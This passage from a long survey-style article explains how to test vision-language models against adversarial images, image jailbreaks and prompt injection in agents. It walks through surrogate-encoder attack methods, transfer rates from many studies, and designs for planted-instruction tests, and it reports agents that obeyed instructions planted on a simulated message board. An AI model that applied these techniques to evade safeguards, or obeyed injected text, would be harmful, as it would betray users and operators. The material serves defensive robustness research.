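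OpenAI doesn't state the number of prompts here either, but it prints 95% confidence intervals, which allow an estimate. If $p$ is the score and $h$ is half the width of the interval, the usual formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{h^2}.$$

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 59.0% on cybersecurity, with an interval from 53.9% to 64.1%, so the half-width $h$ is 0.051 and the implied sample size $n$ is about 360. A sample of that size is enough to establish every difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the table.

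In a second test, the attacker could read the model's answers and adapt over several turns. OpenAI counted a success only if the model withstood every attempt within a given budget. Astra again did better than earlier models. Neither test's description mentions images, so readers can't tell how Astra would respond if the same attackers could put part of a request into a picture.

The card also indicates how much effort went into the separate red-teaming of cyber and biological safeguards. One portion of the automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the compute used to run the model under attack. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the model with its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations.

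These testers had access that most outsiders lack. The private organisations used an interface that showed blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, so they could tell which stage had stopped an attack. OpenAI's internal team could also read the model's reasoning.

Ordinary customers may be testing a stricter model than they realise. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when the company's systems have flagged a user as potentially high risk. Someone who sends several hundred harmful requests from one account could plausibly get flagged partway through, and the success rate would then fall for reasons unrelated to the attacks. A tester can check for this by repeating the first twenty requests at the end of the session.

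### Injected instructions and agents that use a screen

The card covers prompt injection at greater length than images. Besides the internal test in which Astra's safe rate reached 99.79%, OpenAI reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to measure their robustness. The Gray Swan test used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call software tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra with safeguards on, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

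The larger number of attempts explains only part of the gap between the two tests. At the internal test's rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker with 15 independent tries would succeed at least once about 3.1% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵). The rest of the gap presumably comes from harder attacks or different scenarios. The 8.5% also pools all three kinds of agent, so the rate for agents that read a screen could be higher.

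In another test, closer to everyday computer use, OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications, such as email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask the user.

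| Bad outcomes, % | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Leaks of data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Without the policy, Astra's overall rate is about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. With the policy, which users get by default, it is closer to two fifths. The policy lowered the older model's rate much more than Astra's, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks at all. A tester who runs Astra without the policy's instructions is testing a different configuration from the one most users get, and should say so.

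OpenAI doesn't specify whether its agents viewed web pages as images or read the underlying text. This matters for image safety because an instruction hidden in a photograph would reach only an agent that views the page as an image. OpenAI also describes the tasks as relying on confusing circumstances and doesn't mention an attacker who plants instructions.

OpenAI did plant instructions in a smaller test. An agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. GPT-6 Sol engaged about as often as Astra, in 26% of samples, but carried out the unauthorised action in 11%. Whether an agent engages with a suspicious source is evidently a poor guide to whether it will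 obey.

### Later cards in the GPT-6 series

More documents followed within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, has sections on vision, jailbreaks and prompt injection. So does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) of October 26, which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI therefore kept the image test from the original Astra card, at least in outline. The addendum also has a section on whether agents complete sensitive tasks safely, but the October 7 update has no such heading among its safety tests.

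OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, eleven weeks after the Astra card, orders its sections differently. The Astra card covers vision and robustness early, long before it assesses catastrophic risks, while the newer card puts that assessment right after the section on internal deployment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that follows the newer card's section numbers, places safety training and jailbreak robustness under safeguards. Because the two cards' section numbers don't correspond, anyone extending a series of image scores to GPT-6.2 should first confirm that the new card still includes the same test, then match it by description. Agents that work from screenshots are worth retesting, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use.

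Some material on images is in documents other than the main model's card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the company's index of its cards, lists separate cards for a classifier of child sexual abuse images and for ChatGPT Images 2.6. The classifier may be a system-level safeguard on what users upload, so a tester who reads only the main model's card could miss a layer of protection.

### Anthropic and Google

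Anthropic's cards put more weight on what agents do. For its June 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tested the malicious use of computer-use agents, and the model scored between two predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. On a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model up to then. Anthropic applied its findings on attacks against agents to a second model, Fable 5, "by extension".

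Anthropic again tested malicious use and prompt injection separately for the later Mythos 5.1. When users asked an agent to do harm on a computer, the model refused about as often as other recent Claude models. This test measures whether the model declines a harmful task, so a good result is little evidence of how it interprets a harmful picture.

Anthropic's results also show that a model's safety can depend on the product around it. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt (text that the model receives before the user's message) improved its handling of such requests. Developers and testers who use the model without similar instructions would get less protection.

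Google's model cards are shorter. The card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, describes the architecture only as a sparse mixture-of-experts model (one in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token) with native support for text, images and audio. "Native" refers to the inputs the model accepts, and the model may still have a vision encoder. Google reported safety on image inputs separately, but only as a change from the previous model, which shows the direction of the change but not how often either model fails. Outside testing provides some absolute figures for the newer Gemini 4 family, although the headline results for Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* concern chemical and biological misuse and cheating on tasks.

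### How well the expectation holds

The expectation about construction is largely correct. Nothing in OpenAI's descriptions would let a tester pick a surrogate encoder for Astra. The expectation about safety needs a qualification, because the safety material on closed models is extensive but only a little of it concerns images. In the PDF of the Astra card, the Vision section starts on page 12 and the next section on page 13. Monitorability, or how well people can follow the model's reasoning, takes up nearly thirty pages.

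Testers therefore seldom get both design details and safety results for the same model. They know which encoder Qwen3-VL uses but have no safety results from its developer, while for Astra they have many safety results but don't know the encoder. They would need both to investigate whether a design choice causes a safety failure. Among the models covered so far, Gemma 4 and Apertus 1.5 come closer to this than any closed model.

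*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 specific pieces of information. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM.

The fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret because both the indicators and the companies changed between the editions. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, for example, were new in 2025. Newcomers can lower the average even if no company discloses less than before. If two companies score 60 and a third joins with 15, the average drops from 60 to 45. These changes don't affect the finding that companies are especially secretive about training data, because it rests on the 2025 scores alone.

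## Image attacks that use a known vision encoder

Developers of closed models seldom name their vision encoders. The Qwen and Kimi teams name theirs and the public encoders they came from, so a tester can use the public encoders as surrogates. This works only if an encoder and the public one it came from respond similarly to a small change in an image.

For an open-weight model, the tester doesn't strictly need the public encoder that the model's encoder was derived from, because the model's own encoder comes with the download. Knowing the name of the public version is more useful when the target can't be downloaded. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on its own insurance files and sells access to the result without releasing the weights. A customer who knows which open model the company started from can use that model as a surrogate.

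### How an attack on the encoder works

The attacker adds a faint pattern $\delta$ to an image $I$. If $f$ is the surrogate encoder and $D$ measures the distance between two encodings (the encoder's outputs), the general objective is

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(f(I+\delta),\, f(I)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The condition on the right means that no pixel value may change by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, so a person sees the same photograph, but the encoding moves as far as possible from the original. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead moves the encoding towards that of another chosen image so that, for example, a model describes a tank as an ambulance.

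Neither version involves the language model, so the attack takes little compute. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports attacks on four small open VLMs whose encoders made up between 1.6% and 18% of their parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, altering one image using only the encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Attacking only the encoder would save far more compute on Kimi K2.5, whose encoder has about 400 million of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, an encoder of that size needs 0.8 gigabytes of memory, so a tester could attack it on a laptop.

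An altered image has to meet two conditions to work on another model. It must shift the output of the target's encoder, which Zhang and colleagues call cross-encoder transferability. That shift must then change the model's answer after passing through the connector and the language model, which they call encoder-to-model transferability. If a share $p$ of images shifts the encoder's output and a share $q$ of those also changes the answer, the success rate is $pq$. A rate of 40% could mean that 80% of the images shifted the encoder's output but only half of those changed the answer, so the language model often answers the same way despite a bad encoding. It could also mean that only half shifted the encoder's output and 80% of those changed the answer, so the attack often fails to transfer between encoders.

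Zini and colleagues attacked each model's own encoder, so they measured almost in isolation how well an attack carries through from the encoder to the answer. On every model, at least 93% of the altered images changed the description. Targeted attacks succeeded much less often, about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and at most 47% on Granite-Vision. The judge was a small language model that compared one-sentence descriptions, and it may have counted some changes of emphasis as changes of meaning. Zini and colleagues left transfer between architectures to future work, so their results show what an attacker can do with the exact encoder, and an attack built on a surrogate would normally do worse.

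### Misreadings that carry over to other models

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked whole VLMs, including the language model, and found that the damage still spreads mainly through the vision encoder. The encoder's output already carries the harmful signal before it reaches the language model. This only indirectly supports choosing a surrogate by its encoder, because the attacker had the target's own weights in most of their experiments.

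Zhang and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models. They used a public CLIP encoder to alter photographs, then asked other models to describe them. Their own attack changed the description in 55.4% of cases on LLaVA, which has a CLIP encoder, compared with 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3, which are less closely related to the public encoder. An older attack did worse on all three models (46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%), but the gap between LLaVA and the other two was almost the same. A related encoder may therefore raise the success rate by around 15 percentage points, though other differences between the models could account for some of the gap.

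It is perhaps surprising that LLaVA resisted nearly half the attacks. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in the parts of an image that each model relies on. For each model they took the 20% of patches that mattered most and divided the number that two models had in common by the number that either had. The result for LLaVA and a CLIP encoder was 0.112. Two random selections of 20% would be expected to give almost the same value:

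$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 + 0.2 - 0.04} \approx 0.111.$$

By this measure, an attacker who knows which patches matter to the encoder knows almost nothing about which ones matter to the full model. Maps of this kind are crude, so the figure is only weak evidence. But Zhang and colleagues then concentrated their changes on regions relevant to a caption of the image. These regions overlapped better with LLaVA's (0.223), and this was the attack that reached 55.4%.

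Zhang and colleagues also attacked three commercial models without access to their encoders, using several CLIP encoders at once and varying the image during the attack. The success rates were 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. These are higher than the rates on open models because the attack was stronger, and they don't show that the commercial models are easier targets. Showing that a closed model can misread an altered photograph doesn't require knowing its encoder, so keeping the encoder's name secret offers limited protection.

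Misreading an image can do damage without any harmful text, for instance if a moderation system passes a violent picture as harmless. Jailbreaks are harder to achieve because the model has to understand a harmful request and then answer it.

### Jailbreak images and matching encoders

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, searched for universal image jailbreaks, which are single images that make a model answer many different harmful requests. They tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built themselves, which let them vary the encoder, the language model and the training separately. They optimised each image through the whole model to produce harmful answers, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and how useful the responses were.

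Every image worked on the model it was made for, but almost none worked on any other. This held whether or not the two models shared an encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had undergone safety tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues also optimised images against groups of eight models, and each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

They found two partial exceptions, both between closely related models. The first was between models that started from identical weights and differed only in whether they had extra training data. An image made on one of them raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. The second was between checkpoints of a single model. An image made after one pass through the training data lost its effect as training continued. After three passes, the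 model scored about 40% with the image, not far above its score of about 30% without an attack.

One of the failures is more informative than these exceptions for a tester who relies on a named encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues compared two models that started with the same encoder, connector and language model. They trained the connector and language model together from the beginning in one model, but first trained the connector alone in the other. An image that broke the first model had no effect on the second. As they describe it, neither procedure trains the encoder, so the image presumably produced the same encoding in both models and the attack failed at a later stage. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

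They did achieve strong transfer by attacking up to eight "highly similar" models at once, though even this attack failed on the model with the separately trained connector. They have no precise definition of "highly similar", and few testers will have eight near-copies of a commercial product.

Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility of transferable image jailbreaks. They lacked the computing power for more sophisticated attacks and suspect that images give an attacker too much freedom. A typical text attack chooses about 20 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{100}$ combinations. The images in their study allowed about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so many options, an optimiser can nearly always find a pattern that exploits some peculiarity of the target model that other models don't share. If this is right, an attack that restricts the options might transfer better.

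### Two reports of transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues built an attack on this principle in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). They favoured patterns that keep working when the image shifts or changes slightly, and they rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one fixed wording. They made a single image using Qwen2-VL and tested it on five other open models. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average success rate rose from 6% without the attack to 52% with it. On two other sets, it rose from 41% to 71% and from 35% to 58.5%.

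The paper's comparison of versions supports the explanation that too much freedom makes the image transfer less well to other models. Without the restrictions, the image did better on the surrogate (89.8%, against 81.6% with them) but worse on other models (52.0% against 71.8%).

The attack also changes the wording of the request, so not all of the increase comes from the image. On AdvBench, the image made little difference for LLaVA 1.6, which gave harmful answers to 91.2% of requests with the new wording alone and 92.9% with the image added. For Qwen2.5-VL, adding the image raised the rate from 0.4% to 35.8%.

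Cui and colleagues also tried three small commercial models: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They left out the most harmful requests, partly for ethical reasons. The average success rate was 32.3%, compared with 20.0% with no attack. Judging by the percentages, there were about 50 requests per model, so each model gave only five to seven more harmful answers than it did with no attack. An increase that small could be chance for any single model, but chance is less likely to explain all three.

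None of this required knowledge of the target's encoder. The image is a visible pattern with shapes that resemble letters, rather than a photograph with invisible changes. Cui and colleagues suggest that it transfers because VLMs in general learn to read text and recognise patterns. If so, the attack depends more on these shared abilities than on the models having the same encoder.

In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the transfer of attacks between models to vision encoders. They report a 52.8% success rate on nine commercial models, but this is for an attack with three components, only one of which depends on a vision encoder. That component is an image altered so that its encoding resembles a malicious instruction. Of the other two, one hides the harmful request inside a harmless-looking task, and the other adds text that misleads content filters.

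Yang and colleagues tested the components of six open models separately. They made the image using MiniGPT-4's encoder, so the other five rows of the table show how the image transfers to other models.

| Successful attacks, % | No attack | Image alone | Disguised request alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.5 | 90.0 | 72.5 | 100 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 35.0 |
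| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| NVLM-D | 5.0 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 59.6 | 63.3 | 72.9 |

The image alone raises the average from 14.5% to 53.5% when MiniGPT-4 is excluded. This is substantial transfer, but it varies a lot between models. Every model's rate is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 requests per model, so the increase on Llama 3.2 would be three more harmful answers. The full attack did no better than the disguised request alone on Llama 3.2, and it did worse than the image alone on Qwen-VL-Chat.

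Yang and colleagues give no such breakdown for the commercial models, so it's unclear how much the image contributes to the 52.8%. On the open models, the full attack's success rate was on average 9.6 percentage points higher than the disguised request's, and some of that gain may come from the filter text. The image's contribution could well be smaller on commercial models. An older image attack that Yang and colleagues ran for comparison succeeded only about 12% of the time on the same nine. They also cite a rate of 44.3% for an image that transferred to nine unseen models, but that figure comes from the combined attack, so it doesn't isolate the image's effect either.

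### Whether the studies contradict each other

The studies differ in what they tried to make a model do, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict.

| Study | Aim | One image has to work for | Developed on | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zini and colleagues | Wrong description | One picture | Each model's own encoder | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong description | One picture | One or more CLIP encoders | 39–55% on three open models, 67–82% on commercial ones |
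| Schaeffer and colleagues | Harmful answer | Many requests | Whole VLMs | Almost none, except between near-copies |
| Cui and colleagues | Harmful answer | Many requests | One whole VLM | 52% on AdvBench (6% without attack), 32% on commercial models (20% without) |
| Yang and colleagues | Harmful answer | Many requests | One encoder | 53.5% for the image alone on five open models (14.5% without attack) |

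Making a model misread an image is much easier than jailbreaking it. A photograph of a dog has thousands of wrong descriptions, and any of them counts as a success, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the model produces a particular kind of answer that its training discourages. Zini and colleagues found a similar difference within one study. The encoders that they could disrupt at least 93% of the time were far harder to steer towards a chosen description. The 81.7% rate on GPT-5.4 is therefore consistent with the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues report.

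Requiring an image to work for many requests doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to transfer, though Schaeffer and colleagues might have seen more transfer with a separate image for each request. They easily made images that worked for many requests on the attacked model, and breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one. They ran into difficulty when they moved an image to a new model.

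Similarity between models seems to help with both aims, but jailbreaks seem to require more of it. Zhang and colleagues' attack, which aimed to cause misreadings, worked best on the model with a CLIP encoder and still worked about 40% of the time on the less closely related models. For the jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, an identical encoder wasn't enough, and identical starting weights helped only when the later training was nearly the same.

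The results of Cui and colleagues can be reconciled with these failures. Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested that better constraints might produce transfer, and Cui and colleagues added constraints and got some transfer. This narrows the earlier finding, which now looks like a limit of one type of attack rather than a general property of VLMs.

The results of Schaeffer and colleagues still conflict with the image-only results of Yang and colleagues, even though both groups wanted harmful answers, used one image for many requests and tried it on quite different models. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues optimised the encoding and ignored the surrogate's language model, so their image couldn't exploit that model's peculiarities. Another possible reason is that some of their targets were old models with weak safety tuning.

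The controls differ as well. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each optimised image with the image they had started from, which controls for any effect of an ordinary picture. Yang and colleagues label their baseline only "w/o attack". If an irrelevant photograph can weaken an old model's refusals, some of the increase from 14.5% to 53.5% did not come from the alteration. The comparison by Cui and colleagues has the same weakness, because they removed the image instead of replacing it with a plain one.

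An experiment could settle most of this by running the image from Yang and colleagues on pairs of models that differ only in their encoder, with an unaltered photograph as the control. On present evidence, knowing which encoder a model uses is a reasonable basis for testing whether it misreads altered pictures, but a weak basis for predicting that a jailbreak image will transfer.

### When the encoder has changed since its public release

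All these tests are harder to interpret if the developer keeps training the encoder. Chen and colleagues say developers commonly train the encoder jointly with the language model, and the Qwen and Kimi teams did so for most of pretraining. None of the studies above measured how well an attack on public SigLIP or SigLIP-2 works against the resulting encoders.

In the checkpoint experiment, the jailbreak lost most of its effect even though training apparently changed only the connector and the language model. This is indirect evidence, but it suggests that an attacker should expect even less transfer if the encoder changes too. Images designed to cause misreadings will probably transfer better. Zhang and colleagues' images worked about 40% of the time on models with less closely related encoders, and the encoder from which the target's was trained is probably at least as good a surrogate.

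A tester who has the weights can measure directly how close Qwen3-VL's encoder still is to SigLIP-2. The tester alters a few hundred photographs to move their SigLIP-2 encodings, passes them through Qwen3-VL's encoder and records how far its encodings move, using random noise of the same strength for comparison. Suppose the alterations move SigLIP-2's encodings by 0.60 on some scale and Qwen3-VL's by 0.10, while noise moves Qwen3-VL's by 0.08. Then the alterations have barely transferred, and the tester needs a different surrogate. If they move Qwen3-VL's encodings by 0.45, the encoders are still close, and a correct description from the full model means that the connector or the language model has compensated for the change.

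Some training is meant to make an encoder resist attacks. Malik and colleagues built VLMs on encoders that had learned from altered images during large-scale pretraining. These models produced much less toxic text under white-box jailbreak attacks, even without training against jailbreaks. But when they applied the same kind of training to a finished VLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder, it became worse on both normal and altered images. If a technical report mentions adversarial training, a tester should therefore check whether it began with the encoder or was applied only to the finished model.

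Malik and colleagues also found that randomly changing an image before it reaches the encoder is a simple defence for ordinary models. It raised their performance under attack from near zero to a level comparable with that of the resistant models. The attacker knew the model's weights but not how the image would be changed. A commercial product that resizes or compresses uploads might get some of this protection by accident, so if an attack fails on a hosted product, the model behind it may still be vulnerable.

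### Features from several layers

Qwen3-VL and similar designs also pass the outputs of earlier encoder layers to the language model. This should offer some protection against attacks on the encoder's final output, but probably not against attacks that disturb several layers at once.

In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) developed an attack of this kind for a different reason. They argue that attacks that match only the surrogate's final layer fit that surrogate too closely and so transfer poorly. Their method also steers intermediate layers, to make other models give a chosen description. They report better targeted transfer than earlier methods on both open and commercial models, and that the attack still worked when defenders processed the images first.

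The same approach would disturb the earlier levels that Qwen3-VL forwards, if its encoder still resembles the surrogate at those levels. When an attack on the final output fails against such a model, a tester should try attacking several levels before concluding that the design is robust. The technical report is useful here because it documents the extra connections.

### Models without an encoder

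Native models, which give testers no public encoder to start from, are becoming competitive. *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NEO-ov, a native model with 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions. The smaller version scored 91.2 on questions about documents and 83.1 on questions about charts, compared with 93.3 and 79.1 for a Qwen3-VL model of similar size. Chen and colleagues predict that native models will catch up with encoder-based ones at about $10^{22}$ training operations. They estimate that Kimi K2.5 used roughly a thousand times as many, so the computation required is unlikely to stop large developers from switching.

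Even a tester who has a native model's weights can't take the shortcut of developing the attack on a small public component. In NEO-ov, two light layers turn each region of 32 by 32 pixels into a token, and the main network does the rest of the visual processing. An attack on those two layers alone would miss most of that processing.

Diao and colleagues note, however, that several earlier native models learned their visual features by imitating a pretrained encoder. These models may have picked up some of the encoder's weaknesses, so the encoder would be a reasonable first surrogate. NEO-ov initialized its early layers with weights from an older native model, NEO, and NEO's layers could also serve as a surrogate. Both ideas are untested. Neither Diao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured robustness to altered images, so there is no evidence yet on whether removing the encoder makes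 a model safer or only harder to test.

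## Tests built from a model's documented visual skills

Testers can examine how a model handles the content of an image without access to its encoder or weights. A VLM can follow a handwritten request only if it can read handwriting, so each visual skill a developer adds creates another kind of input that safety tuning has to cover. Technical reports often disclose these skills when they describe the training data. The Qwen team, for instance, reported the number of samples of text in images and described training on desktop, mobile and web interfaces.

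It is easy to turn such a description into a test, but few of the people who built the tests below started from one. They mostly reasoned from how VLMs work in general, or from earlier attacks. The reader usually has to make the link between a particular report and a particular test.

### Requests written inside images

If a developer trained its model to read text in pictures, a tester can put harmful requests in pictures. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, ran a simple version of this test. They drew three samples of 140 requests from a public collection and machine-translated them from English into six other languages. They gave three models each request twice, once as typed text and once as an image of the same words in black on white, with no accompanying text. They then used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

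| Harmful answers, % | GPT-4.1-mini, typed | GPT-4.1-mini, image | Llama 4 Scout, typed | Llama 4 Scout, image | Qwen2-VL, typed | Qwen2-VL, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Spanish | 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| French | 1 | 13 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| German | 2 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Czech | 1 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 | 21 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 29 |
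| Valencian | 1 | 32 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 16 |

In English, two of the models did about as well on images as on typed text, and Llama 4 Scout gave fewer harmful answers to images. In Czech and Slovenian, all three models did much worse on images. Derner and Batistič attribute this to gaps in safety training for languages with less data, but they don't base that explanation on any developer's account of its training. A tester could use the Qwen3-VL report to choose languages more precisely. The Qwen team added 29 languages to the model's text-recognition data but described no comparable work on refusals, so those languages are a sensible place to start.

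Misreading may have hidden part of the effect. When GPT-4.1-mini received Slovenian requests as images, its refusal rate fell by 25 percentage points (from 79% to 54%), but harmful answers rose by only 19. Some of the lost refusals probably turned into confused or harmless replies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, deal with this by calculating a second success rate that leaves out the inputs a model misunderstood:

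$$\text{conditional success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful answers}}{\text{requests} - \text{misunderstood requests}}$$

Suppose a model misreads 40 of 200 images and gives 32 harmful answers. The ordinary success rate is 16% (32 of 200), and the conditional rate, which counts only the images the model read correctly, is 20% (32 of 160). The ordinary rate describes the current model, but the conditional rate is a better estimate for a successor that reads images well and has the same safety tuning.

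MMJailBench also separated the effect of the image from the effect of the wording. It combined 272 harmful aims with six styles of wording, five kinds of accompanying picture and two formats (typed, or written in an image), and tested the resulting 16,320 cases on 16 models. The wording made the biggest difference. Putting the instruction in an image did not consistently raise the success rate, but pictures that suggested authority, such as identity credentials or authorisation documents, weakened refusals. A report that mentions text recognition therefore shows that a model can take a request from an image, but not that it is more likely to comply with a harmful request presented that way.

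Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *MM-SafetyBench*, an earlier test set that is still in use. They argued that developers typically train the connector on data without safety examples, so a relevant picture might get a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. They described this training only in general terms and cited no developer's report.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Llama 2. They then moved the key phrase of each question from the typed text into an image. They made three images per question, for a total of 5,040 text-image pairs: a generated picture of what the phrase describes, the phrase in writing, and both together.

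On the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate was 41% for typed questions and 72% for images combining a picture with a written phrase. But five of the scenarios, with 708 of the 1,680 questions, concern politics or legal, financial and medical advice, where the model's answers counted as failures 88% of the time even without an image. In the other eight, which include fraud, malware and hate speech, the average was 11% for typed questions, 16% with the picture, 55% with the written phrase and 56% with both. For this model, nearly all of the effect came from reading text rather than recognising objects.

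### Several images, memes and video

Some developers train models on several images at once, so that they can compare charts or follow an illustrated manual. This suggests testing for harm that appears only when the model combines the images, as the test set MIS does. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the 510 items in MIS alongside two related sets in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL...*. SIUO has 167 items that pair a harmless picture with a harmless question to produce an unsafe answer. For example, someone might send a photograph of poisonous mushrooms and ask how long to fry them. MemeSafetyBench consists of internet memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge, and its smaller version has 390 items.

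Ma and colleagues chose these sets to cover different kinds of failure and didn't derive them from any developer's account of its training data. The reader is again inferring the link to documented skills.

The cause of a failure on these sets is hard to identify. A model that gives a frying time may have recognised the species but missed the danger, or it may not have recognised the species. More training on refusals would do little for a model that can't identify the mushroom. A tester can find out which happened by asking the same model, in a new conversation, what the photograph shows. If it correctly names a poisonous mushroom, the problem lies in its safety behaviour.

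For video, the corresponding test spreads content over several frames. Wang, He and colleagues found in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* that harmful requests succeeded more often as video than as still images. They attribute this to less safety training for video, but don't cite a developer's report on this point. Technical reports can help a tester avoid mistaking a failure to read the video for safe behaviour. Kimi K2.5, for example, averages up to four consecutive frames, so a word that appears in only one of them may be too faint for the model to read. A tester should check that the model can describe what the video shows before counting its refusals.

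### Instructions hidden in screenshots

If a developer trained its model to control a screen, a tester has reason to try indirect prompt injection through screenshots. MMJailBench notes that attackers can plant instructions in documents and retrieved content, but it tests jailbreaks, as do the other test sets in this section, and in those the request comes from the user. Readers must therefore infer for themselves that training on screenshots is a reason to test for injection through them.

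Such a test needs an ordinary task, such as looking up a library's opening hours, and a web page with a planted instruction unrelated to the task. The tester can keep the test harmless by having the instruction call for a harmless action, such as clicking a marked button on a test page. The attack succeeds if the agent performs that action. This is easier to judge than a jailbreak, because the tester can check a log of the agent's clicks. The tester also needs a control run on the same page without the planted instruction, since agents sometimes click the wrong thing anyway.

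Some agents read a page's underlying text instead of a screenshot. To test vision specifically, the tester has to put the instruction inside a picture and confirm that the page's code doesn't repeat it.

Documentation of image resolution also helps. Gemma 4 represents an image with at most 70 to 1,120 visual tokens, depending on the setting. For a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each token at the highest setting covers roughly 43 by 43 pixels, about the size of a short word in small print. At the lowest, each covers about 172 by 172 pixels, which could hold several lines. A planted instruction in small type might fail at the lowest setting only because the model can't read it. The same model could be vulnerable at a higher setting, which a user who wants the model to operate a computer well would probably choose.

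### Plain requests and adversarial ones

Ma and colleagues distinguish plain harmful requests, which make no attempt to get around a model's safeguards, from adversarial inputs, which are designed to do so. They classify MIS, SIUO and MemeSafetyBench as plain, and MM-SafetyBench, JailBreakV-28K and VLJailbreakBench as adversarial. The plain sets show how a model responds to careless or openly malicious users, while each adversarial set shows how it responds to a particular collection of tricks.

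In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built JailBreakV-28K to test whether attacks on language models also work on the VLMs that contain them. They collected 2,000 harmful requests covering 16 safety policies and turned them into 89,940 text jailbreaks, using known methods on eight language models. They kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models and paired each one with four images (a blank, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture on the topic), which made 20,000 cases. Another 8,000 cases use image attacks, including the type in MM-SafetyBench.

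The text attacks worked on the ten open VLMs that Luo and colleagues tested, whatever the image showed, so most of this set measures a weakness that VLMs inherit from their language models. The set's builders relied on the general design of VLMs, but a technical report can make the test more specific. The Kimi Team names Kimi K2 as the language model in Kimi K2.5, so a tester can try known text jailbreaks for Kimi K2 on the newer model.

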